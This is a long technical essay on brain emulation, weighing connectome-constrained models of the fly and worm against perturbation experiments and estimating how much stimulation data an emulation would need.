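The same question has come up about foundation models of the brain, which are large neural networks trained on recordings pooled from many animals or people. *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others released or began building such models in 2026. It also describes a debate in *The Journal of Neuroscience* between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault over whether models that successfully predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works.

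We have good reason to expect these models to predict well. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* points out that groups of neurons share patterns of activity, that different subsets of cells reveal the same patterns, and that the patterns are similar across individuals. So a network trained on many brains can learn them. But this redundancy also makes individual connections hard to determine, as it did in the partly recorded artificial networks that Arani and colleagues studied.

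More data of the same kind won't necessarily fix this. In *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (2026), a survey of many of the models behind this approach, Kong, Deng and colleagues list identifying causal links as an open challenge. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (2026), Mariya Toneva suggests using AI models as model organisms that researchers can perturb and alter. This could reveal a lot about how the AI model works, but if the model has learned only from passive recordings, perturbing it has the same limits as any other virtual perturbation.

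Sourmpis and colleagues don't rule out that larger models trained on more data could pass perturbation tests without built-in biology, but nobody can tell from the models' scores on ordinary recordings whether they would. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* describes leading models that seemed to predict brain activity equally well. The models differed when researchers used them to generate images meant to control neurons' firing precisely and showed the images to monkeys. The images reached the neurons only through the eyes, so this was a milder test than stimulating the neurons directly.

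## Whether a wiring diagram can stand in for perturbation

Sourmpis and colleagues improved their cortical models' predictions of perturbations by ruling out kinds of connection that are rare in the cortex. A connectome rules out far more connections. Only about 0.01% of neuron pairs in the fly brain form a synapse, so we know that nearly every possible weight is zero before anyone records activity. Some neuroscientists therefore expect that an emulation constrained by a connectome would need little or no stimulation.

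There is a good case for using a wiring diagram instead of perturbation. Passive recordings can't separate the weights of inputs that always rise and fall together, but a modeller who reads the weights off a map doesn't have to separate them. An unrecorded cell can make two others look connected, but a complete map includes that cell and its synapses onto both. A map also reduces the number of unknowns. A network of 1,000 of the model neurons described earlier has a million possible weights. If anatomy supplied them all, only 1,000 gains and 1,000 thresholds would be left to fit.

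### What a connectome contains

To make a connectome, anatomists slice a preserved brain very thinly, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and trace each neuron through them. The result shows some of the quantities that an emulation needs, but others are only partly visible, or not visible at all:

| Quantity | In the connectome? | What modellers usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Which neurons connect | Yes | Use it directly |
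| Number of synapses | Yes, with some detection errors | Use it directly |
| Sign (excitatory or inhibitory) | Indirectly | Infer it from the predicted transmitter or from gene expression |
| Strength of each synapse | No, though size is a clue | Assume one value for many synapses |
| Gain, threshold and timing | No | Copy values from other studies, or fit them |
| Neuromodulators and neuropeptides | No | Leave them out |

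The weight of a connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ is roughly

$$W_{ij} = s_{ij}\,n_{ij}\,c_{ij}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the sign, $n_{ij}$ is the number of synapses and $c_{ij}$ is the strength of one synapse. A connectome gives $n_{ij}$. According to Kording and colleagues, the size of a synapse and the types of cell it joins predict much of the variation in strength for some classes of synapse, but synapses that look alike can behave differently. A preserved brain also can't show which neuromodulators were acting at a given moment.

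### Recording a few neurons when the wiring is known

The main example of passive data succeeding comes from a theory of networks with known wiring. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) simulated a "teacher" network, representing the brain, and a "student" network, representing a modeller's copy of it. Both had the same connections, but the student lacked the teacher's single-neuron parameters, such as gains and biases (constant inputs that act like thresholds). They adjusted the student's parameters until it matched the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked its predictions for the rest. Two of the teachers used real fly connectomes, one from the larval circuit that drives movement and the other from the adult head-direction system.

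The preprint *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* reports that networks with the same connectome often performed the same task with different internal dynamics. Recording a small subset of neurons could remove this ambiguity, so that the dynamics of a student network agreed with those of the teacher network it was modeling. Without the connectome, the student could not infer the activity of unrecorded neurons.

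The number of neurons that must be recorded depends on the dimension of the network's activity, not the network's size. Low-dimensional activity makes wiring hard to infer, but it helps a modeller who already has the wiring, because recording a few well-chosen neurons can then reveal what the whole network is doing. The theory also provides a way to choose which neurons to record first.

A four-neuron circuit shows how this can work. A drives C and D, and both of them drive B. Every weight is 1, and the map shows this. C and D each multiply their input by an unknown gain, and B adds up what it receives. Suppose a recording of A and B shows that B's activity is always three times A's:

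| Gains of C and D | B when A is 1 | B when A is 1 and C is silenced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 and 1 | 3 | 1 |

A recording of A and B fits either row. But if an experimenter also records C, without stimulating anything, and finds that its activity equals A's, then C's gain is 1 and D's must be 2. The modeller can now predict D's activity, which nobody recorded, and the effect of silencing C. Without the map, no passive recording could have separated the effects of C and D on B, because C and D always rise and fall together.

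The argument fails if the map gives synapse counts but not strengths. C's weight onto B could then be 0.5 or 2.5, with D's weight making up the difference. A neuron's gain can compensate for an error that scales all its incoming synapses by the same factor, but not for errors that vary from synapse to synapse.

The theory also assumes that the modeller has the right equations and the wiring of the same brain that was recorded. But the fly connectomes come from different animals than the ones whose activity modellers try to predict. The model would also have to include neuropeptides and other non-synaptic signals unless their effects were negligible, and in the worm the wiring diagram misses some of these signals.

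Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's result concerns activity and dynamics, and it doesn't follow that the student also recovers the teacher's parameters. In the four-neuron circuit it would recover both, because the circuit is linear and each hidden cell has a single unknown. But the student could assign almost any gain to a hidden cell that stays far below its threshold throughout the recording and still match the activity perfectly. The student's prediction could then be wrong if someone stimulated that cell. So passive data can be enough for the states the recording covers, but the theory does not guarantee correct responses to every perturbation.

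### A visual system with 734 unknowns

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, fitted a model using wiring and a task, but no recordings. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Neurons of the same type share a time constant and a resting voltage, and all connections between the same two types share a strength per synapse. This leaves 734 free parameters, compared with well over a million for a model without the connectome.

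The team trained the model on clips from an animated film to estimate optic flow, the direction and speed of movement at each point in an image. A second network translated the activity of the model's neurons into the estimate. This network received only the activity at a single moment and couldn't detect motion by itself, so the fly model had to detect it.

They trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with measurements from 26 earlier studies. The median prediction across these ten models gave the correct preference for all 32 cell types known to prefer either brightening or darkening. The models also correctly predicted that T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark edges.

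Some of this came from anatomy alone, since models with the right wiring and random parameters accurately predicted whether neurons preferred brightening or darkening, though they predicted direction selectivity poorly. Sparse wiring probably helped too. In a separate test, the team trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, then tried to reconstruct each one from its connections and its task. The correlation between reconstructed and true activity was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections were present, but only 0.38 when 80% were. When the reconstruction also had rough estimates of connection strength, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density.

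Wiring and task still left important ambiguities. T4c cells respond to upward motion in real flies. The 50 models fell into three groups:

| Preferred direction of T4c cells | Average task error |
|---|---|
| Upward (correct) | 5.297 |
| Downward | 5.316 |
| None | 5.357 |

The upward and downward groups differ in error by less than half a percent, but Mi4 and Mi9, two of the cell types that feed T4c, have opposite roles in the two groups. Keeping only the models whose T4c cells prefer upward motion corrected the predictions for Mi4 and Mi9 as well. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory leads one to expect this kind of result, since measuring one cell type corrected the predictions for others not used in the fit.

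The comparison with earlier studies used responses to visual stimuli, so it doesn't show how well the models predict the effects of perturbations. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) perturbed the models. In 40 of the 50, silencing the outputs of T4 and T5 left the optic-flow response intact in at most two of eight test clips, while the other ten were less affected. All 50 have the same wiring and learned the same task, so at least some of them must differ from the fly in how much they depend on T4 and T5.

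Dhawan also tested the models on a stimulus they hadn't been trained on. Flies turn when they see a stationary pattern whose brightness repeatedly rises gradually and then drops. They turn much less when T4 and T5 are silenced. Dhawan predicted that at least 35 models would signal motion in the direction the flies turn, for both versions of the pattern. Only three did so for each version, and none for both.

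Lappalainen and colleagues found that models with lower task error had more realistic direction selectivity, with a correlation of 0.60. That accounts for about a third of the variation, so choosing the best performers helps but is unreliable. The task may also be wrong, because nobody knows whether the fly's motion circuit evolved to estimate optic flow in the form the film clips required. Kording and colleagues point out that a different task might need different parameters.

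### A whole brain with one unknown

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simplified the neurons much further. They simulated about 127,400 neurons of the adult fly brain, giving every neuron the same properties and every synapse the same strength. Nearly all the values came from earlier studies, and the team chose only the synaptic strength.

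Each neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire model, which adds up its inputs, gradually forgets them, and fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. Its voltage $v$ and input $g$ follow

$$T\frac{dv}{dt} = g - (v - v_{\text{rest}}), \qquad \tau\frac{dg}{dt} = -g$$

with $T = 20$ milliseconds and $\tau = 5$ milliseconds. When an excitatory neuron fires, $g$ in each receiving cell jumps by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between them. An inhibitory neuron lowers $g$ by the same amount. Solving the equations shows that the voltage rises by at most 16% of the jump, because the input fades faster than the voltage can follow. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so a resting cell fires if about 160 excitatory synapses are active at once. The single constant therefore determines how easily activity spreads through the entire brain.

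The team used the model to predict the effects of stimulation and silencing, mainly in the circuit that makes a fly extend its proboscis to feed. They then carried out many of the same perturbations in living flies:

| Prediction | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Activating 11 of 106 cell types extends the proboscis | Optogenetic activation of all 106 | 10 of the 11 did, and so did 4 of the other 95 |
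| Silencing 6 cell types reduces feeding responses to water | Optogenetic silencing | 5 of the 6 did |
| Silencing 5 other water-responsive types does not | Optogenetic silencing | 4 of the 5 did not |
| Taste neurons called Ir94e suppress the response to weak sugar but not to strong sugar | Optogenetic activation | Correct |
| Of two groups of touch neurons wired to a grooming cell, only one activates it | Activation with calcium imaging | Correct |

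The last prediction is especially interesting because both groups have many synapses onto the grooming cell (103 and 78). In the model, the second group also excites three cells that inhibit the grooming cell, and silencing those three lets the grooming cell respond. The experimenters have not yet tested this explanation in flies.

Overall, 91% of the 164 predictions that the team could test agreed with experiments. Without the screen of 106 cell types, the figure was 84%. Guessing "no effect" for every type in that screen would have been right 87% of the time, so a better summary of the screen is that the model found 10 of the 14 types that extended the proboscis and wrongly picked one other.

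The model built by Shiu and colleagues is the best evidence that anatomy can stand in for perturbation. It had one adjustable number, and it predicted which neurons would cause or block a behaviour without needing recordings. But most of the predictions were yes-or-no answers, which can be correct even when the strengths of many synapses are badly wrong. Shiu and colleagues doubt that the predicted firing rates are accurate. Predicting the size of responses is harder, as the worm model built by Randi and colleagues showed.

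The model's mistakes follow from what it leaves out. Its neurons have no baseline activity, so inhibiting a cell has no effect unless something else is exciting it. The model missed the role of Phantom, an inhibitory cell type, probably because Phantom works by releasing other cells from inhibition. It also missed Usnea, a cell type that strongly affects feeding. Disrupting a gene needed to process neuropeptides in Usnea had the same effect as silencing the cells, so they may rely on signals that the wiring diagram doesn't show.

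Flies may also be an unusually favourable case. Mineault notes that wiring varies little between flies and determines much of what their circuits do, whereas learning shapes much of what the mammalian cortex does.

### Whether the real wiring beats a scrambled one

When a connectome model works, modellers often shuffle its connections to check whether its success depends on the specific wiring. Shiu and colleagues shuffled the weights 100 times. Activating the sugar neurons always made the main feeding motor neuron fire with the real weights, but did so in only one of the shuffled networks.

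A shuffled network can fail for reasons unrelated to its detailed wiring, though. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) compared the fly connectome with randomised versions that allowed different amounts of long-distance wiring. In the least constrained versions, activity spread to nearly every neuron by the second step, so it could hardly differ from one picture to another, whatever the detailed connections were. Therianos (2026), in *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, used a stricter control, rewiring the brain of a fly larva while preserving the number and strength of each neuron's connections. The network's overall response depended mostly on those statistics, while the exact wiring affected where each input went.

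The starting parameters can also bias a comparison between real and random wiring. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, trained the fly vision model with each. After five training steps, the error was 0.514 with the real wiring and 0.698 with the random wiring, but both had started from parameters already trained on the real wiring. When both started from the same random parameters, the errors differed by 0.002. The study covered at most ten steps, so it doesn't show which wiring would be better after full training.

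Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, tested how much the answer depends on the parameters that a connectome leaves out. One test used a model of the mushroom body, where flies learn which smells to approach or avoid. The score was how accurately the model remembered 60 smells. Liu compared the real wiring with a version that shuffled the outputs of the odour-coding neurons, called Kenyon cells:

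| How Liu chose the unmeasured parameters | Advantage of the real wiring |
|---|---|
| Tuned so that the real wiring works, then used for both | +0.09 |
| Tuned separately for each wiring | +0.09 |
| Tuned separately, but only within values consistent with other experiments | −0.09 |

The result depended almost entirely on the share of active Kenyon cells that belong to a subtype called α′β′. Tuning the model until it worked tended to select a low share, but calcium imaging in flies suggests about 44%. At shares near that value, the model with the real wiring learned the task in only one of 120 parameter settings, and its memory was close to chance. Since real flies learn well, the model is probably missing something, as Liu also concludes.

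Other results were robust. In a model of the fly's compass, the real wiring could hold a direction in darkness with 42% of the 400 parameter settings that Liu tried, while fully rewired versions never could. The real wiring also kept its advantage in the mushroom body when Liu mixed up the dopamine signals for reward and punishment. Anatomy can therefore support some conclusions about a circuit without accurate parameters, but modellers have to vary the parameters to find out which conclusions those are.

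The deciding measurement in the mushroom body came from passive imaging of odour responses, so a missing parameter doesn't always require a perturbation. However, that measurement was a single summary of how many cells were active, not the input-output function of any one cell.

### Parameters that work for one fly's compass

An emulation will probably have to combine data from several animals, because mapping a brain destroys it. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, tested whether parameters found for one connectome work in another. They extracted the fly's compass from the connectomes of four flies. The compass is a ring of neurons in which a bump of activity marks the fly's heading and persists in the dark. They also made five variants that kept the fly the same and changed one processing step, such as the software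 that detects synapses.

They trained networks with each fly's wiring to remember a heading, adjusting the neurons' gains and a few other parameters. The trained networks were typically off by 0.3 to 1.6 degrees. They then moved the parameters to another fly's wiring, matching neurons by their position on the compass. The typical error rose to between 82 and 92 degrees, about the same as the 90 degrees from random guessing.

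In a later test, the team trained networks with random noise, which made them less precise but more robust, and then refitted about 30 gains, one for each cell type, after each move:

| New wiring | Typical error before refitting | Typical error after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Same fly, weak connections filtered differently | 45° | 8° |
| Same fly, different synapse detector | 83° | 61° |
| Different fly | 88° | 57° |

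Changing the synapse detector was about as damaging as changing the fly. On the team's main measure of wiring distance, the two detectors' maps of one fly differed about 80% as much as the maps of the two most similar flies. A modeller therefore can't assume that two connectomes differ because the animals do.

The failure reflects the training as much as the flies. The networks relied on almost exactly balanced feedback to store a heading without input. Even a memory that keeps 99% of its value at each step loses a third of it in 40 steps. Increasing or decreasing all the weights by 1% raised the noise-free networks' errors to between 10 and 28 degrees. Real flies probably don't depend on such exact weights. Their compasses drift gradually in darkness, and sight or plasticity may correct the drift.

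Yad and Nabila also cite earlier work that turned each of the four connectomes into a working compass by rescaling a few cell types. So each fly's wiring appears able to support a compass, but the right parameters differ between connectomes. They connect this with Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory, which they take to imply that many parameter sets give the same dynamics in one connectome. The set that training finds for one connectome need not be close to one that works for another.

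Emulating a brain would therefore require refitting the parameters to each wiring map, using data from recordings or perturbations unless behavioural data were enough.

### What a realistic virtual fly shows

The digital sphinx, a virtual fly body connected to a worm's wiring diagram, walked realistically. This showed that realistic walking proves little when a trained network connects the connectome to the body. Tuthill and colleagues built the sphinx in response to virtual animal models, some of which people had described as brain "emulations" or "uploads". The editors of *eLife* judged the evidence for the basic claim solid, but asked for more extensive analyses and a better description of the methods.

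Realistic behaviour supports a wiring diagram only if a wrong diagram would have failed to produce it. In the feeding model of Shiu and colleagues, the output is the firing of the fly's own motor neuron, and shuffling the weights almost always abolishes it. The sphinx, however, produces realistic behaviour with the wrong animal's wiring.

The virtual flies that played computer games online in September 2026 mostly fail this test too. Their connectome includes the ventral nerve cord, so modellers could in principle drive a virtual body through the fly's own motor pathways. But according to Mineault, most of the demonstrations with available source code didn't run a complete loop from sensation to movement. Some trained a very flexible controller on top of the connectome, and others altered the network itself through training, which makes the original wiring "beside the point". Running a complete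 loop through an unaltered connectome remains a research problem.

The connectome can still be useful for simulating behaviour. Mineault welcomes the demonstrations as a way for the public to take part in science and thinks some may lead to real findings. But checking whether a virtual fly's neurons have the right input-output functions would require a perturbation, such as silencing a cell type in both the model and the animal.

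### Learning physiology from images

If wiring alone is not enough, more detailed images of brain tissue might be. Kording and colleagues propose an "ultrastructure-to-dynamics compiler", a machine-learning system that would use images of ultrastructure, the fine structure inside and around cells, to estimate the strength and timing of each synapse and the electrical properties of each part of a cell. The images would also show which molecules are present and how they are arranged, including the receptors that detect transmitters. One way to get such images is expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve tiny details.

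The system would return a range of plausible values for each parameter instead of a single estimate. A modeller could then run the simulation many times with different values from these ranges and see how much the predictions varied.

To train it, researchers would need paired data. They would stimulate a piece of tissue, or change it with drugs or genetic tools, measure how its synapses and cells respond, and then preserve and image the same tissue. Kording and colleagues think useful training data would have to cover hundreds of synapse classes, as well as different cell types and brain states, with several kinds of perturbation for each class. They say no suitable dataset exists.

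The proposal therefore still requires perturbation, but only of a sample of synapses and cells. Researchers would use that sample to learn how structure relates to function, then apply the relationship to brains that nobody had stimulated. This would be a great advantage because imaging is getting cheaper much faster than recording is. The team cites an estimate that the amount of data from electrical recordings doubles only about every seven years.

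The approach depends on whether the images contain enough information. If two synapses look identical in every measured molecule but one is twice as strong, training could not teach the system to tell them apart, though it could report a wide range of possible strengths. A twofold range might be harmless in the feeding circuit but too wide for a compass that tolerates less than 1% error, unless the circuit has feedback that corrects such errors. The relationship between molecules and synaptic strength could also change between species or brain states, which the team considers a real difficulty.

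Kording and colleagues would preregister tests of the system's predictions for new perturbations at three levels. The system would predict how a synapse responds under drugs missing from the training data, how a cell's excitability changes when something alters its channels, and how the activity of a circuit's whole population changes under stimulation.

They suggest starting with the retina, where researchers can control the light coming in, record the spikes going out, and recognise most of the cell types. They accept that if the method fails even there, the programme fails. The worm would be a second test. Its wiring is already known, so researchers could measure how much the molecular information improves on it.

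## How many perturbation experiments an emulation would take

Even a system that infers physiology from images would first have to learn from perturbed tissue, so every route to an emulation depends on how much perturbation data experimenters can collect. Haspel and colleagues estimated how much would be needed for *C. elegans*, whose nervous system is small enough that experimenters could in principle stimulate and record every neuron. Their working estimate is about 250 hours of recording, but it ranges from about a day to more than three months depending on their assumptions.

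### The calculation

The estimate treats each neuron's function as a weighted sum of $K$ building blocks, so fitting a neuron means estimating $K$ weights. Haspel and colleagues suppose that a neuron with a single input would take about 10 seconds of recording, or around 100 observations. A neuron with $K$ weights then takes $K$ times as long, provided that all the building blocks vary equally. If they don't, the weakest ones need more data. Let $c$ be the ratio between the largest and smallest components of the activity. Error depends on variance, so the penalty is $c^2$:

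$$\text{time} = c^2 \times K \times 10 \text{ seconds}$$

Random stimulation evens out the components, and the paper takes $c = 3$ as the worst case under stimulation. With $K = 10{,}000$, this gives 900,000 seconds, which is 250 hours, or a little over 10 days. The paper mistakenly prints "250 days", but its example of 900 worms recorded for 1,000 seconds each is correct.

| What the neuron does | $K$ | Time if $c = 3$ | Time if $c = 1$ |
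|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up its inputs | 30 | 45 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Lets any two synapses interact | 1,000 | 25 hours | 3 hours |
| Working estimate | 10,000 | 250 hours | 28 hours |
| Has many three-way interactions | 100,000 | 104 days | 12 days |

The number of neurons doesn't appear in the formula, because one recording of the whole nervous system provides data for every neuron at once.

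The formula also shows why they consider stimulation essential. In undisturbed recordings, the largest components are thousands of times the size of the smallest. Setting $c$ to 1,000 and $K$ to 10,000 gives about 3,200 years. This is an overestimate, because the formula treats every component as if it were as weak as the weakest, but even a thousandth of that would be about three years of continuous recording.

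### What the estimate takes for granted

The formula assumes that each neuron is linear in its building blocks. Real neurons also apply a response curve to that linear sum. Haspel and colleagues acknowledge this but expect it to make little difference, because such curves tend to be simple and smooth. I think the larger problem is that the modeller has to know the right building blocks in advance. Picking the 10,000 that matter from a million candidates would take extra data.

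The 10 seconds also affects how precisely each weight is estimated. If a neuron's input and noise are about the same size, 100 independent observations give a standard error of about 0.1 on the input's weight. Reducing that to 0.01 takes 100 times as much data, which would increase the 250 hours to nearly three years. Getting 100 observations in 10 seconds also requires 10 images a second, and the stimulation atlas of the worm's head used two. At that rate, the 250 hours would become 1,250.

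The calculation also makes assumptions about the animals. It needs recordings of every neuron, and existing ones cover about half. It pools data from hundreds of worms as if they shared one set of functions, but their wiring differs, and averaging working circuits may produce one that doesn't work. If all of a neuron's weights changed between roaming and resting, each state would need its own 250 hours.

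The largest set of passive recordings that Zanichelli and colleagues describe for freely moving worms covers about 1,000 minutes from roughly 60 animals, a fifteenth of the working estimate. The stimulation atlas amounts to at most 75 hours. The shortfall in hours is not enormous, but the atlas used sparse pulses, far from the dense random stimulation that the formula assumes.

In the paper's simulation of 100-neuron networks, adding perturbations helped much more than recording for longer. Haspel and colleagues varied the density of connections from 1% to 50% (the worm's is about 6%) and perturbed between 1% and 50% of the neurons. Each time step represented about 20 milliseconds, so a run of 1,000 steps represented about 20 seconds. The simulated neurons added up their inputs before applying a fixed curve, so each had at most a few dozen weights to find. The simulation is good evidence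 for the part of the calculation in which perturbation helps by reducing $c$, but it doesn't show how long it would take to identify a neuron with 10,000 parameters.

### The proposed worm experiment

Collins, in *Model Organisms for Whole-Brain Emulation*, reports that the plan is playfully named "The Worminator Project". It avoids the demanding step in the worm atlas of steering a laser onto one chosen neuron at a time. Haspel and colleagues would instead breed worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of making the light-sensitive protein. An ordinary flash over the whole worm would then activate only the few neurons that have it, which would differ from worm to worm. They expect about 80% of the worms to have one, two or three such neurons (the binomial formula gives 72%), and the 13% or so with none would serve as controls.

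Each step of the routine would run automatically:

1. Fluid channels carry ten chemically paralysed worms at a time under a microscope, which images all of them about ten times a second.
2. The microscope records calcium signals while brief, weak flashes drive the light-sensitive neurons. Keeping the flashes weak limits the spread of activity through chains of synapses.
3. Software identifies each neuron from a colour code that a set of added genes paints onto the worm's cells.
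4. For some of the worms, the team then expands the body and images its wiring and molecules.

They estimate that one such set-up, running continuously, could process about 50,000 worms a year, which they consider clearly enough to measure the effects of all pairwise stimulations, about 90,000 in total. This total matches the number of ordered pairs in which one neuron receives the light and another responds ($302 \times 301 = 90{,}902$). The plan seems to provide more than enough worms to measure those pairs, since each neuron would be light-sensitive in about 333 of the 50,000 worms.

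Interactions between neurons are harder to measure. To see whether A and B together do something that neither does alone, an experimenter would want worms in which both respond to the light. A given pair has a 1 in 22,500 chance of this in each worm, so it would occur in about two worms a year. Over a year, about one pair in nine would never occur, and only one trio in 70 would occur at all. In the 900 worms of the paper's example, the average pair would occur 0.04 times. The 250-hour estimate therefore depends on varying every building block, but stimulation in the proposed worms would mostly vary single neurons.

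Natural activity supplies some combinations without extra experiments, because B is sometimes active when the light drives A. But the paper also suggests mildly silencing all the neurons to stop activity from spreading, which would remove many of these combinations. Raising the chance of expression to 1 in 30 would make each pair 25 times as common, but it would also put about ten light-sensitive neurons in each worm, all driven by the same flash. To separate their effects, the analysis would have to compare worms in which A had different partners, and so would depend more on the assumption that worms are alike.

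### Choosing each stimulation from the results so far

An experimenter can also reduce the data needed by using the responses so far to choose which neurons to stimulate next. Wagenmaker, Mi and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this in *Active learning of neural population dynamics using two-photon holographic optogenetics* and tested it on recordings from mouse motor cortex. Each recording covered 500 to 700 neurons, imaged 20 times a second, while two-photon holograms stimulated random groups of 10 to 20 cells. The 2,000 trials, about 20 for each of 100 groups, took about 25 minutes.

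The method estimates a matrix $H$, in which each entry is one neuron's total response over time to a brief stimulation of another. For 663 neurons, $H$ has about 440,000 entries. But the recorded activity was low-dimensional, and a model with interactions of rank 35 predicted it almost as well as an unrestricted one. In a rank-35 model, the network responds to only 35 independent patterns of input, apart from each neuron's response to its own stimulation. This reduces the number of free parameters in $H$ to about 45,000, roughly a tenth as many.

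Stimulating along a pattern that evokes no response teaches the experimenter nothing more once that is known. So the method estimates $H$, finds the patterns that evoke the most response, and spends half of the next round on them. It spends the other half stimulating evenly in all directions, in case the estimate is wrong, and then repeats the process with a longer round. The main part of the squared error is

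$$(d-r)\,\mathrm{tr}\big[(V^\top \Sigma V)^{-1}\big] + r\,\mathrm{tr}\big[\Sigma^{-1}\big]$$

where $d$ is the number of neurons, $r$ is the rank, $\Sigma$ adds up the stimulation delivered in each direction, and the columns of $V$ are the $r$ patterns that matter. The first term falls when the experimenter concentrates on those patterns and the second when the stimulation is even.

This formula also limits how much data adapting can save. With 663 neurons, rank 35 and the same total stimulation, the best division between the two goals needs about 1.4 times less data than even stimulation. The saving grows at lower ranks but never exceeds a factor of 2.

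Two tests of Wagenmaker and colleagues' method for choosing which neurons to stimulate gave roughly similar results. In the first, they used their fitted models as simulated brains. Random or uniform stimulation needed 1.5 to 2 times as many trials as the method in three of the four datasets, and the method gained less in the other. In the second, they replayed the real experiments, letting the method choose the order in which it received the recorded trials, and scored its predictions for 20 groups of neurons whose stimulation trials they had held out. It needed as few as half the trials that random ordering did, but in the worst case it did no better. They expect larger gains in a live experiment, which the paper doesn't include, because the method could choose from more than the 100 recorded groups.

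Halving the data needed is useful, but the saving applies to total effects in a network assumed to be linear and low-rank. An emulation also needs the direct effects.

### Which geometry to assume

Müller, Hennig and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Geometric Assumptions in Active Learning for Non-Normal Neural Dynamics*, compared Wagenmaker's method with the stimulation design by Ogino and colleagues. Wagenmaker's method spreads stimulation evenly over perpendicular directions, while Ogino's does the same with the activity that stimulation evokes. Both work best if the network is normal, meaning that its modes are perpendicular, but many brain circuits probably aren't normal. Feedforward chains and Dale's law both make modes overlap, so the network briefly amplifies some inputs before they fade. Partial recordings can also make such a network look like a line attractor.

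The team simulated 100 neurons whose recurrent activity had only three dimensions, and built normal and non-normal versions. They also tried two methods of their own. "Hybrid" combines features of the older two. "Balanced" estimates the three input patterns that drive the network's modes and stimulates each equally often, even though the patterns overlap. The table gives the average number of stimulations each method needed to reach a set error:

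| Method | Three main dimensions, normal network | Three main dimensions, highly non-normal | All the weights, highly non-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wagenmaker and colleagues | 56 | 116 | 83 |
| Ogino and colleagues | 116 | 313 | 74 |
| Hybrid | 16 | 42 | 88 |
| Balanced | 25 | 19 | 193 |

For the three main dimensions, the set error is what random stimulation achieved after 1,000 trials, so Balanced was about 50 times as efficient as random stimulation in the highly non-normal network. But Balanced was the slowest at finding all the weights, where Ogino and colleagues' method did best. (The all-weights column uses a different set error, so its numbers aren't comparable with those in the other two columns.) Experiments should therefore concentrate on a few dimensions if the goal is to predict most of a population's activity. An emulation needs the other weights too, so the 50-fold gain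 in efficiency is mostly irrelevant to building one.

Müller and colleagues also relaxed their assumptions. When they made the simulated network nonlinear, Balanced needed more than 2,000 stimulations to catch up with Hybrid, and in the highly non-normal case no method reached a low error. Hiding neurons from the recording also distorted the estimated geometry. The fitted network looked more normal than it was when few neurons were visible, and less normal than it was when a medium share were visible. They have not yet tested the methods on recordings from animals.

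For the worm, I would plan on adaptive stimulation saving about a factor of two, whereas the uncertainty in $K$ is a factor of 100. The first few hundred worms would probably be most useful for reducing that uncertainty, by checking whether models with interactions between synapses predict responses to new stimulations better than models without them.

### From the worm to larger brains

If the number of neurons doesn't enter the formula, a fly should take no longer than a worm. The catch is that the formula assumes someone can record every neuron and drive all of its inputs independently, and this gets much harder in larger brains. One way to see the scale is to ask how long it would take to stimulate each neuron just once, at the pace of one every 30 seconds used for the worm atlas:

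| Animal | Neurons | One pass through the brain |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 302 | 2.5 hours |
| Fruit fly | 130,000 | 45 days |
| Mouse | 70 million | 67 years |
| Human | 86 billion | 82,000 years |

Experimenters can go much faster than this. The mouse cortex recordings ran a trial every 0.75 seconds and stimulated 10 to 20 neurons per trial. That pace would cut each estimated time by a factor of about 600, bringing the estimate for the mouse down to 40 days. But this works only for cells the light can reach, and it measures each neuron's effect only once, as part of a group.

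Access to neurons is the harder problem. Haspel and colleagues judged that nobody could yet record all of a fly's neurons and identify each one, or stimulate every cell type in turn during a brain-wide recording. In the mouse, the largest recordings cover only around 1% of the brain's neurons, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. A mouse cortical neuron receives input from thousands of cells, and no one can record all of them.

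A human cortical neuron has around 10,000 inputs, and Haspel and colleagues say that identifying its function by stimulation seems infeasible. By their formula, if the neuron simply added up its inputs, $K$ would be 10,000, the same as the working estimate for the worm, and the experiment would take 250 hours. But 10,000 inputs form about 50 million pairs. If every pair could interact, the experiment would take about 143 years, and if every trio could too, nearly half a million years. Most of those interactions are surely absent, since many synapses are too far apart on the cell to affect each other, but an experimenter would need some way of knowing which to leave out. Even the 250-hour experiment would require independent control of 10,000 cells scattered through a living person's brain.

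### Learning the translation in small animals

To get around this, they propose using the worm as a "Rosetta-stone". As in the proposal to infer physiology from images, researchers would learn how structure relates to function. They would do this by stimulating worms and relating the responses to the worms' wiring and molecules, then use what they learned to infer function in brains too large to stimulate. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend much the same strategy, with larval zebrafish and flies as well as worms.

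The reasoning is that mapping structure scales better than recording activity. Fixed tissue doesn't move or die, so anatomists can slice and image it for as long as they like. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 a neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion, but mammalian neurons may cost more because they are larger and harder to trace.

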